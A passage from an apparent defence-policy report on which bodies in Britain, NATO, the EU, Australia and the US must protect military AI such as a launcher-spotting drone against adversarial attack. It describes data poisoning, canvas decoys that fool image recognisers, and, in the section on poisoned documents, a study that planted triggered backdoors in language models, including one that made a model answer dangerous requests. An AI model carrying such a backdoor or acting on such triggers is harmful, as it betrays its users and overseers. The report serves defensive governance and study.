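The British rules cover two of the attacks that matter most for the drone. Teams must analyse data poisoning as a security risk, and they must consider an enemy who causes a wrong output through "a misleading input". A canvas launcher is a misleading input in the ordinary sense, so the rules cover the decoy more directly than the American Section 1512 does. A cyber office could still object that the paragraph belongs to a chapter on security. That objection is weaker in Britain because the ministry separately requires assurance of how a system behaves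 outside the conditions it was designed for, and names enemy action as a likely cause of such conditions.

In JSP 936, the ministry defines "robust" as able to handle inputs outside the intended design, which could include snow. It covers protection against "adversarial action" under "secure". A drafter who copies only "robust" into a requirement therefore leaves out that protection, which the ministry asks for.

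The duties during use are weaker. Somebody must monitor the drone's surroundings, to check that it is still working in the conditions it was designed for, and somebody must monitor its performance. These checks suit a change such as a move from desert to forest, but the check on surroundings would not detect a painted canvas decoy in an ordinary field. Monitoring performance requires knowing the right answers, and if the drone reports a launcher behind enemy lines, its operators may learn whether it was right only after a strike, if at all. Having a subject expert check AI output that supports important or risky decisions would probably offer more protection against decoys, but this is recommended, not required. The ministry also notes that systems may need to defend and monitor themselves, but it does not require anyone to build them that way.

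Under the directive, if an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, users must take it out of service until the appropriate level has reviewed it. The ministry doesn't specify who gives the order. In practice this will be whoever commands the unit or runs the programme, if that person learns of the problem.

The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot comply are told to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised to review the text at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026. Anyone citing a paragraph should check that it is still current.

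### The senior officer who answers for AI

Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the three services, the equipment-buying agency, the Hydrographic Office and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker the ministry owns.

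These officers must make sure that every AI project in their organisation has suitable assurance. When a project moves from developers to users, the outgoing officer must check that the receiving organisation has someone accountable for it, and the incoming officer must understand and accept the risk. The same officer must be satisfied that any foreign-made model or data meets British policy. Each year the organisation's board sends a statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

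By the ministry's own account, these officers are not the single accountable person whom the American rules lack. They are not responsible for technical delivery, for assuring individual systems or for deploying them in operations, and they do not develop, test or certify anything. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical" and adds that the officers do not control every organisational lever. Most risks stay at local level with the senior responsible owner, who runs the programme.

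If decoys fooled the British army's drones for a month, the army's senior AI officer would have to explain whether the army had a working way to identify that risk and pass it upwards. The programme's owner would have to explain why the drone was vulnerable, and the commander would have to explain why the unit kept flying it. The British arrangement improves on a general duty shared by all because each person has a specific responsibility, but nobody is responsible for the deception as a whole.

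Security may also be neglected in a role built around ethics. The annual document is called a "Statement of AI Ethical Assurance", and *Laying the Groundwork* sums up the risks that organisations understand well as legal, safety and ethical. Security falls under the ministry's ethical principle of reliability, so a thorough statement would cover it. But a board could provide extensive evidence on bias and human control and barely mention enemy deception. It would help if reviewers required the statements to include results from tests under attack.

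Skilled people are also in short supply. The ministry reports that this was the most significant challenge in all of the officers' statements. In some organisations, technical experts help the officer alongside their main jobs. Other organisations say they don't yet use AI and will adopt the central guidance when they do.

Some organisations have also appointed working-level responsible AI officers, who can take a problem directly to the senior responsible AI officer. The ministry compares them to the people who run safety programmes, and it sees those in military units reporting AI incidents and reducing risks, among other tasks. It calls the early examples a model for success but gives no figures. The idea is attractive for detecting deception, because an officer inside a drone unit would hear an analyst complain that half of the launchers identified last week had turned out not to be real.

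*AI and Defence*, a law firm commentary by Whittaker, describes a practitioner's handbook that the Defence AI Centre published in 2026. The handbook sets out the evidence a project needs and how developers, programme owners and senior AI officers escalate problems. It treats assurance as a cycle that continues through deployment. Suppliers do not have to appoint their own senior AI officer. The section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

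### Who in Britain understands the attacks

Other bodies hold most of the technical knowledge. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy on AI ethics. The Defence AI Centre gives technical guidance and coordinates training. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research arm, has published a short guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems. Its own senior AI officer oversees the laboratory's use of AI, not the army's.

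In November 2024 the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government bodies, universities and companies to study security threats that involve AI. If its scientists found a pattern that blinded the drone, they would depend on the army to change the model or stop flying it, and JSP 936 gives the laboratory no part in that decision.

JSP 936 gives senior people a say before a system enters service. Teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and severity of harm. Critical cases go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, or exceptionally to a minister, while moderate and minor cases stay within the organisation. AI that contributes to physical attacks gets special attention, and the policy unit must see such projects if the ethical risk warrants it.

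The rating can understate the risk of adversarial attack because teams base it on residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. A team that has trained the drone's recogniser on some pictures of decoys might assume that this control works and rate the risk as moderate. That assumption could be badly wrong, since determined attackers have defeated many published defences, and with a moderate rating the file would never reach the people senior enough to question it. An approving official can correct for this by requesting a second rating that assumes the defence has failed.

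### What NATO promises and what members must do

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, with a section on minimising interference in allied AI. The published summary warns that state and non-state actors will probably try to exploit defects in the alliance's systems. Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the central commitment, that "Allies and NATO" will "strive" to protect the use of AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". This plainly describes adversarial attack and is broad enough to cover both poisoned data and trucks painted to deceive AI. But the duty falls on NATO and all its members together, and they only have to try to fulfil it.

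NATO shifted the emphasis in its revised strategy of July 2024. The public summary keeps a heading about minimising adversarial interference, but the three paragraphs under it concern international norms, disinformation and strategic foresight, and none contains a requirement to protect models. One of the strategy's aims is to "protect and monitor our AI technologies", which could include watching for attacks, but the summary gives no details of the monitoring.

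This may stem from a confusion of terms. "Adversarial use of AI" means an enemy using AI, for example to produce fake videos, whereas an adversarial attack on the alliance's own models may require nothing more advanced than paint. By June 2026, NATO's listed aims for its two AI strategies included protection against adversarial use but not protection of allied models, though NATO still promised on a companion page to help shield new technologies from "interference and manipulation". The full text of the revised strategy may contain more, but NATO released only a summary with few details at its launch, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported.

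NATO's main body for responsible AI is the Data and AI Review Board. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to its terms of reference, the board serves as a forum, writes toolkits that members may use if they wish, and is developing a certification standard. Project owners inside NATO's own organisation periodically assess themselves against six principles, of which reliability is the closest to security. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, and the terms give it no power to inspect or suspend a system.

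The planned certificate would be a "process standard", covering how an organisation works. A drone team could follow a sound process and still field a recogniser that canvas can fool. NATO expects evidence about the recogniser itself to come from test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for speeding up defence innovation. The revised strategy calls for allied facilities to be able to determine whether an application is safe to use. The country that owns the system decides whether anyone has to obey an unfavourable result.

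The members therefore control nearly everything that would protect the drone. They buy it, approve it, fly it, investigate its mistakes and keep the data. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* describes allied intelligence as fragmented across national systems and shared selectively, and proposes shared computing infrastructure that would let each country keep ownership of its data.

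This division works poorly when one ally acts on the output of another ally's model. If a Dutch drone marks a launcher and a Polish battery receives the position, the Poles cannot examine the Dutch model or its training data, and they may not receive the picture. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO's digital arsenal* describes a similar limit in Link 16, the alliance's standard for exchanging battlefield data, which carries identified tracks but not the raw radar returns behind them. A decoy that fooled the first system would reach the second as a confirmed target, without the details that might raise doubts about it.

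In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, a British marine who helps to run NATO's intelligence staff, described the rules that are missing for intelligence produced with AI. He said allies have to know whose model to use, on what training data, with which documented assumptions and at what level of confidence. He was speaking about commercial intelligence. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he wants one common model and interface across the alliance. A common model would let every member check the same system, but it would also give an enemy a single model to study and defeat.

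Pressure for common systems has grown since then. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies pledged to make new capabilities interoperable, including drones and AI models. The Council's analysts point out that whoever defines the common standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. The standards will also determine what evidence about a model allies share along with its output, so any requirement to pass on warnings about decoys should be included early.

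### European law protects the civilian version

The European Union has strong legal language on adversarial attack, more complete than that in most military documents, but most of it does not apply to armies. Article 15 of its AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

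The wording leaves many questions open even for civilian products. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the parallel ones for general-purpose models. It also draws on machine learning research to assess how hard the provisions may be to put into practice, and is meant to help the people who write the technical standards.

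Article 2 excludes systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army drone designed to find launchers is therefore outside the Act. The exclusion depends on purpose, so if a company sells the same recogniser to a civilian agency, that version may come under the Act. If a supplier has already prepared evidence on attacks for civilian regulators, a defence buyer can make handing it over a condition of the contract.

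The nearest equivalent for military systems is the work of the European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries cooperate on equipment and research. One of its working groups produced the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, published in May 2025. The ministries approved it in December 2024, according to a Delft University catalogue entry.

In the white paper's annex on risks, the European Defence Agency warns that adversarial attacks can compromise deep learning systems that otherwise match or surpass people, and it illustrates how attacks can target different phases of a model's life. In the annex on the properties of a trustworthy system, the agency lists "introduce errors and simulate attacks" among the ways to measure one of those properties. A national ministry could copy that into its test requirements now. Until one does, the drone's owner has no duty to follow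 it, because a white paper is advice and the agency neither buys the drones nor commands the units that fly them.

### Australia's accountable officer

Australia's Department of Defence assigns accountability more clearly than Britain does. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for a capability at its current stage. This might be a capability manager or a design authority. When the capability moves from purchase into service, a new officer takes over, and the department requires a record of the transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document and communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls. Officers remain accountable for the decisions they made at earlier stages.

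Signed transfers are a sensible way to trace responsibility when poisoned data causes a failure years later. If someone planted bad training images in 2024 and a drone misread a convoy in 2027, an investigator could follow the signatures back to the official who accepted the data. This works only if that official knew enough to record where the data came from.

The department is vague about adversarial attacks. It wants AI to perform reliably "with resilience to change or interference", which an official could read as covering enemy deception, radio noise or a software update. It requires Accountable Officers to monitor and report on how people detect and correct unintended bias and harm, but does not mention looking for deception. It provides for testing and for reviews after an incident, but does not name anyone with the power to halt a system. It also says all personnel are responsible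 for using AI responsibly, which does not help anyone decide whom to contact about a suspected decoy.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre develops ways to check compliance with the policy. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, follows its own ethical framework.

More of the technical detail appears in the government's Information Security Manual. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, editions before December 2025 introduced controls against prompt injection and against storing models in formats that can run arbitrary code. The December edition added controls on the integrity of models and training data and on monitoring performance. These protect a headquarters chatbot well, but they are general cyber security controls, and there is little reason for such a manual to cover the use of paint and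 canvas to deceive the drone's vision model.

Australian officers know about the problem. An article on The Forge, a defence department website, warns that adversarial attacks can lead troops to fire on their own side, and that coordinated attacks could impair commanders' awareness of the situation. The article does not assign anyone the task of defending against them.

### France, India, Japan and China

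Public information on the next four countries is less complete. The outlines below describe arrangements as governments first announced them, and later orders may have changed the details.

In 2024 France created a strong central agency for defence AI, AMIAD, which reports to the armed forces minister and both develops and coordinates AI for the forces. Engineers who build a recogniser are well placed to know how it fails, so an agency of this kind could do much of the protective work itself. But it would also have an interest in its own models looking good, so someone outside the agency should attack them. AMIAD's founding texts should establish whether it has a specific duty to defend models against deception, or can withdraw one from an army unit.

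In October 2024, India's Chief of Defence Staff launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. Its principles include reliability and robustness, and safety and security. Common criteria help testers and suppliers know what they have to show, but an evaluation framework leaves open who monitors a system after it passes and who acts if it starts to fail.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 on AI in the research and development of defence equipment. The ministry sorts projects by risk and reviews the riskier ones on legal and technical grounds. A review could reject a drone before anyone had spent much money on it. But the guidelines cover development, so a unit that meets decoys years later would need a separate order. On the civil side, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office joined agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea and elsewhere in guidance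 on the supply chain risks of machine learning, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) updated in March 2026. That guidance is for organisations in general and creates no military duty.

China is the hardest to assess. Its government's published positions on regulating military AI, including a 2021 paper for a United Nations weapons meeting, address what states should do but do not identify which Chinese office is responsible. In 2024 China reorganised its forces and created separate branches for cyberspace and for information support, either of which could plausibly protect military models. No Chinese order assigning the task to a named body is publicly known, but the Chinese military publishes little about its internal duties, so such an order may well exist.

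### The answers side by side

The table gives the four answers for each arrangement. "Unconfirmed" marks an open question and should not be read as a no.

| Arrangement | Body named | Adversarial attack named | Detection in use named | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, JSP 936 | A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each organisation | Yes, including poisoning and misleading inputs | Partly: performance and surroundings, but not attack | A halt is compulsory, but the directive names nobody to order it |
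| NATO | Allies and NATO jointly, with the review board for guidance | Yes, in 2021, as interference, manipulation or sabotage | Only a general aim to monitor AI | None for the board |
| EU, defence agency | A working group that advises ministries | Yes, in the annex on risks | Unconfirmed | None |
| EU, AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk civilian systems | Yes, in detail | Yes, where appropriate | None over exclusively military systems |
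| Australia | The Accountable Officer at each stage | No, only "interference" | No, only bias and harm | None named |
| France | AMIAD | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| India | The armed forces, under a common framework | Robustness and security named, attack unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Japan | The defence ministry | Unconfirmed | Outside the subject of the guidelines | Possibly, before development |
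| China | None publicly known | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Among the documents with clear answers, the detection column is the weakest. In their public texts, Britain, NATO and the EU's defence agency all recognise that an enemy may attack a model, but none clearly orders a military unit to look for signs of an attack. The column on stopping a system is nearly as weak. Commanders can already ground their own drones, so the drafters may have seen no need to repeat this, but they could have helped by stating what evidence should lead a commander to ground one.

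### One lead body, or duties along the existing chain

A ministry that wants to fill these gaps can either give one body the lead on protecting military AI or add the task to the existing jobs of buyers, testers, commanders and security staff.

The best argument for a lead body is that few people can do the work. Britain's organisations all report a shortage of skilled staff, and 17 of them are unlikely to each recruit a good team to attack their systems in tests. One team could serve them all, and it could also spot weaknesses the services share. A pattern that defeats the army's recogniser may defeat the navy's too, but each service on its own would know only about its own failure. Suppliers would also benefit. The British ministry warns of fragmented efforts and duplicated work where organisations lack the maturity to be good customers for AI.

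One weakness of a lead body is its distance from operations. Its staff don't fly the drone and may not know that the enemy in a certain valley has started painting trucks. A lead body may also be unable to enforce its advice. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division lacks the means to do so, and NATO's review board, though respected in the alliance, cannot oblige a member to do anything. A less obvious danger is that once an office has "AI security" in its title, everyone else may stop thinking about the subject.

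Spreading the duty gives it to people who can act on it. The programme owner has the budget to retrain the drone's model, and the commander can ground the drone the same day. The British Ministry of Defence tends to favour this approach. It told its organisations to adapt existing processes instead of duplicating them, and it maintains that established roles for governing software stay the same when the software includes AI.

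The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on expert interviews and a workshop, gives this approach some theoretical support. It argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be much greater. If so, existing cyber staff should be able to extend their work to cover military AI.

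The argument is convincing for stolen models, altered files and corrupted data stores. It is less convincing for canvas decoy launchers, which armies have traditionally left to intelligence staff. Each part of the problem may therefore be familiar to a different chain of command. An enemy who uses a stolen copy of the drone's model to design a canvas pattern combines a cyber operation with a traditional decoy. The cyber staff could investigate the theft while the intelligence staff studied the canvas, without either being required to tell the other.

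Divided responsibility can also weaken each time a system changes hands. Australia's documented transfers and Britain's rule that the incoming officer must accept the risk both address this well, and any ministry could copy them cheaply. These measures preserve what the previous holder knew, but they can't supply knowledge of attacks that holder never looked for.

Suppliers have begun to argue for a mixture of central and distributed responsibility. Thales (2026), which sells defence electronics, calls on the British ministry to adopt a "distributed but coordinated" model, with trusted data, red teaming for each mission and protection against adversarial attack. Thales has an interest in the recommendation because it would sell many of those services. The model is still close to what Britain already has on paper, with senior AI officers across the organisations and a central policy unit and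 AI centre.

There is no public evidence that either arrangement has caught a real attack, so the choice has to rest on how each would probably work. The most defensible way to divide the duty is by the four kinds of responsibility. Accountability and the ordinary power to stop a system should stay with the programme owner and the commander, since a distant office would use that power late or not at all. A central body should hold the scarce expertise. It can keep a list of known enemy tricks, test the services' systems by attacking them, and collect reports of odd failures from every service. It needs a written mandate to demand those reports, because a unit under pressure will rarely volunteer them.

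Models that several services share call for an exception. If the army, the navy and an ally use the same recogniser, the army's commander can ground the army's drones but cannot withdraw the model from the others. A central body that has confirmed a backdoor in the model should be able to suspend it across the national forces and warn the ally the same day. None of the public documents from Britain, NATO or Australia gives a body that power, and this gap will matter more under plans for common models.

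## What programme offices, suppliers and approving officials must do before use

A commander can ground a drone over a weakness only if she knows about it, and most weaknesses are easier to find before the drone enters service. In the United States, the programme office, as system owner, writes the contract, and the supplier delivers the model with any evidence the contract requires. Engineers and security staff check the model and the evidence, and an authorising official then decides whether the system may operate.

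Suppose the army buys the launcher-spotting drone from a large contractor. The contractor bought the recogniser from a small software firm, which paid a third company to collect and label the training images. The people who could have kept poisoned images out are three contracts away from the official who approves the drone for use.

### What Section 1513 asks of contractors

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act is the main statutory provision on what suppliers will have to do. In the text that AGORA reproduces, Congress directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, supply chain risks, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It must also include an evaluation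 of commercial products for monitoring AI.

Congress named data poisoning in this provision, unlike in Section 1512, but did not name evasion. "Adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" most naturally means altering the system, and a decoy does not alter it. If the Secretary wants the framework to cover decoys, he will have to add them.

Besides the finished model, the framework covers the source code, the model's parameters, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate the system, so the labelled images are covered. But the duty to protect them falls on a "covered entity", which is one that has a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host the technology. The software firm and the image company in the example have no such agreement. Read literally, the section binds only the large contractor, unless the Secretary requires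 it to pass the terms down. A programme office can write that requirement into its own contract without waiting for the Secretary.

Congress also told the Secretary to prioritise the most capable AI systems and to match security to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. A small image recogniser may therefore get lighter requirements than a large language model, even if a missile crew relies on the recogniser. The requirements must be narrowly tailored, and the Secretary must weigh the harm of slowing AI development. A supplier who objects to an expensive check on training images can cite both provisions.

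The Secretary must apply the framework to contractors by amending the department's acquisition regulations or through "other similar action". Ferraro (2026) notes in *CMMC For AI?* that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract requirements, and asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026. The framework must build on existing schemes such as the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which Ferraro says began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and was not final until autumn 2025. Until a requirement appears in the regulations or the contract, the supplier has nothing to comply with under Section 1513. A contracting officer should check the current regulations for a requirement and, if there is none, write her own terms.

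### What only the supplier can do

The image company knows who took each picture and who drew the box around each launcher. If the company kept no record of this, the army cannot recreate one later. The supplier also controls who can change the labels or the model's parameters during development. The government can demand and audit evidence of those controls, but it does not see edits as they are made.

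The department's Responsible AI Toolkit gives programme offices a useful list of questions. A 2024 copy in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers where the data came from, who collected it and why, who labelled it, and how it was later changed, as well as plans to track model versions alongside their test results. These are only questions, so the programme office has to turn them into contract deliverables.

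Testers also need records of what the contractor trained on. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a department manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, which testers can't confirm without those records. Later testing can't make up for missing records. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because models can react to small changes in input and depend in complex ways on their training data.

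### How few poisoned documents an attacker may need

A recent experiment shows why buyers should ask where data came from as well as how good it is overall. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malicious text it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

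The team trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally received more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

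To measure success, they gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the output's perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. The attack failed on every model with 100 documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If all documents were about the same length, an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A supplier could verify 99.99% of that data and still leave unchecked more than 60 times as much text as the attack needed. So a contract should not treat a high percentage of verified data as proof of safety.

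The experiment tested a crude effect, gibberish, that a user would notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code. The team also tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an existing model of 8 billion parameters answer dangerous requests when a prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but in that test the attacker could alter the smaller dataset used to adjust a finished model. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

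The researchers planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but they put the documents directly into the training data and trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. ExecutiveGov therefore overstates the result when it reports that an attacker need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model "of any size". The attacker must also get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. The researchers tested only language models, so their result doesn't show how many pictures would corrupt the drone's recogniser.

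The finding matters most for headquarters chatbots. The Pentagon already uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, and the suppliers train these models partly on public text. The military can't screen this text because it doesn't hold it, so the suppliers have to.

### What the Tailoring Guide adds

The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is the Department of Defense's fullest account of who does what. It adapts the Risk Management Framework, the department's usual process for approving computer systems, to AI. The second version, from July 2025, covers AI that the department or its contractors operate, including in weapons. Because it is guidance, offices may choose the measures they consider appropriate and feasible, but every system still needs authorisation. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in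 operation, but offices should use it when they upgrade those systems and in annual security reviews.

| Stage | Main work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Put security standards in the contract; check suppliers and the origins of data | System owner, with acquisition and cybersecurity staff |
| Model development | Protect data and model files; scan, repair and retest | Data scientists, AI developers and cybersecurity team |
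| Deployment | Add evidence about the model to the host system's file; decide on authorisation | System owner and cybersecurity team, then the authorising official |
| Monitoring | Look for unexpected behaviour and hostile inputs; review controls at least yearly | AI and cybersecurity teams |
| Disposal | Securely destroy the model, its data and its test results | No role named |

The department lists seven groups involved in model development, from data scientists to lawyers and end users. Cybersecurity teams help protect datasets from poisoning, while project, data and system owners decide who may use the data. AI developers must follow good security practice and consider the risks in a model's outputs. The whole team must test whether the model performs within accepted limits, but none of the seven descriptions includes finding out how it performs against an enemy trying to fool it.

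The main change in the second version was a set of controls for the models themselves. At the design stage, these include recording where components came from, confirming that they are genuine and detecting tampering. During development, staff should limit access to data, require two people to approve certain changes, screen personnel and check files for unauthorised alterations. They should also keep earlier configurations so they can return to one if a new model turns out to be corrupt. Once the system is in use, the controls include checking inputs, filtering outputs and monitoring.

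Together, these controls offer good protection against an intruder who wants to alter the recogniser, but little against a decoy. The department lists evasion among the threats to deployed systems, but the remedies it gives are configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. None of these keeps a canvas launcher out of the camera's view. A check on inputs would accept the picture because it is a valid image of a canvas object. Monitoring might reveal a problem, but only after the drone has started reporting launchers that don't exist.

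### What the September instruction puts on record

*Accelerated Mission Software* (Department of War, 2026), the Chief Information Officer's September software instruction, is binding, although offices can request exceptions. Most of the guide is not binding, but the instruction makes the guide's security requirements compulsory for the AI tools that teams use to write proprietary software.

The software's evidence package must include a record of models, versions and significant datasets, similar to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The record must cover what a team used "to generate or test software". For example, if a programmer used an AI assistant to write the drone's flight code, the team must record the assistant.

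It is less clear whether the team must also record the images that trained the recogniser. The requirement could cover them, because the recogniser is software that the images arguably helped to generate, and the stated purpose is to make "AI-driven components" traceable. But the requirement is in a section on using AI to develop software, so a contractor could reasonably take it to mean coding tools. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* describes a draft instruction, numbered 8430.AA, that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials" recording models and training data. Judging by its number, this was probably an earlier draft of instruction 8430.01, but the signed procedures contain no separate bill of materials for AI. A programme office that wants a list of the training images should therefore ask for it explicitly.

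The instruction also leaves a gap by exempting software funded as research or as an early prototype until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Developers may well collect much of their training data during those exempt years. By the time the army has to produce evidence about the drone, the people who gathered the images may have left, and nobody may know where the images came from. Research offices could easily avoid this by keeping the record from the start.

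Other parts of the instruction clearly cover the recogniser. For each AI-enabled capability, the service or agency must assess the risks, set measurable performance benchmarks, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. The programme office should make sure at least one benchmark measures performance under attack.

Suppliers must also report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a period that the Chief Information Officer sets. The contract should state that a paint pattern that defeats the supplier's recogniser counts as a software vulnerability, because the supplier might not think of it as one.

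### What an authorising official accepts

Under the Tailoring Guide, the computer system that hosts a model needs an authorisation to operate, while the model itself needs only a lighter review called Assess Only, which covers its source, training background, scan results and security tests. Staff add the results to the host system's file, an assessor examines the file, and the authorising official decides whether to authorise the system. For the drone, the evidence on the recogniser goes into the file for the whole drone.

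By signing, the official accepts the cybersecurity risks that remain after the team has fixed what it can. If serious flaws remain, she can refuse to sign or let the system operate under a documented plan to deal with them. In some cases she may accept a system that nobody monitors, provided she records her reasons and obtains an exception to policy.

An authorising official's signature covers less than a commander might assume. According to the Department of Defense, these officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. A recogniser that mistakes canvas for a launcher has performed badly, but its security has not been breached, so the official can properly approve a drone that is secure against intruders and easily fooled by decoys. Someone else, most sensibly the system owner, needs to accept the risk from decoys in writing,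 and the official should ask to see that document before signing.

In February 2026 a Marine Corps official said that AI was being certified like ordinary information technology. This was one official's view, and the guide's controls for models show that the department wants more. But ordinary certification concentrates on access, settings and known software flaws, so it can miss where the training data came from and how the model responds to deliberate deception. A model with a backdoor can also pass, because the harmful behaviour is in its parameters and no catalogue of known flaws describes it. The department acknowledges that it has no "one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough, so an official without machine learning expertise may find it hard to tell when a file contains too little.

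The approving official may also have little time. Courtney, a navy officer, reports that authorisation routinely takes three to six months or longer in the army, navy and air force, but the Secretary's January 2026 memo calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release. The memo also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive parts of the Tailoring Guide, but not Section 1513, because it is statute.

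Adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new authorisation, although the cybersecurity team must assess the model and the approving official can require a new authorisation if the risk has changed. A headquarters could therefore replace its chatbot's model every month under the approval the official gave for the first model. The official can prevent this by naming the approved model version in the authorisation and requiring staff to consult her before they replace it.

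Reusing evidence can also save time. Courtney complains that the services do not formally recognise each other's certifications of a model, so each service starts again. The September instruction tells authorising officials to accept standard evidence from the department's shared software platforms instead of repeating assessments. This makes sense for a scan of the same file but is riskier for tests against deception, because a recogniser that resisted one enemy's decoys in the desert may fail against another's in a forest.

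### Closed models and inspectable ones

How much evidence anyone can gather depends heavily on the type of model the programme office buys. The supplier of a closed model lets customers use it but keeps its parameters and training data private. An open-weight model comes with its parameters but usually not its training data. A programme office can also pay for a model and obtain both the parameters and the training data.

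| What the military wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model | Model with its training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try inputs and measure outputs | Yes, within the supplier's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm that the model has not changed | Mostly on the supplier's word | Yes | Yes |
| Use the model's internals to look for weaknesses | Only if the supplier agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Trace and screen the training data | Only if the supplier agrees | Usually not | Yes |
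| Retrain it after finding a problem | Only if the supplier offers this | Yes | Yes, and without the suspect data |

Current policy favours models that others have already built. The Department of War (2026) wants experiments with America's leading AI models throughout the department, and many of the strongest are closed. The September instruction also directs offices to consider existing, open-source and commercial software before they develop their own. Using existing software saves money and time, but the military often accepts a model without having observed its training.

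A closed model has some security advantages. Its maker may employ more specialists in attacks on AI than the programme office does, and an enemy has to steal the model or probe it from outside. The buyer can rely less on trust by requiring a fixed version, notice before any change, a description of how the supplier screens its data, and access for cleared government evaluators. A large supplier may refuse some of these terms, particularly if the military is a small customer.

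Open weights allow more checks, but they don't make a backdoor easy to find. They also let the army retrain the model on clean data, but a backdoor may survive, so the army still needs to know where the original data came from. An enemy can download public weights and practise attacks on an exact copy. For open-source components, the September instruction requires offices to examine who controls the project, how it reviews contributions and whether a hostile state could influence it.

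For the drone, the army should insist on receiving both the recogniser and its training images. The model is small, the images are specific to the task, and a small team could review how the suppliers collected and labelled them. Insisting on the same access is harder for a headquarters language model, because nobody could read all of its training text and a closed commercial product may be much more capable than the alternatives. Buying a closed product can be reasonable, but the file should list the checks the supplier would not allow, so that the authorising official knows which risks she is accepting without evidence.

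## Who attacks the system in tests, and what the tests can show

An army that has the drone's recogniser and all its training images can study them for weeks and still not know whether painted canvas will fool the drone. To find out, someone has to put canvas in a field and fly the drone over it. In the United States, four different jobs are similar to this field test, and a programme office that confuses them may believe that someone has tested its drone under attack when nobody has.

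### Research, two kinds of testing, and red teaming

Researchers who work on defences try to make models in general harder to fool, and they may never see the army's drone. Developmental testers check whether the drone meets its specification while the engineers can still change it. The programme office runs this testing and the supplier often does much of it, so the testers know where the model is weak and can get a flaw fixed within days. But the programme manager decides how hard the testers try to break the drone, and she has a schedule to keep.

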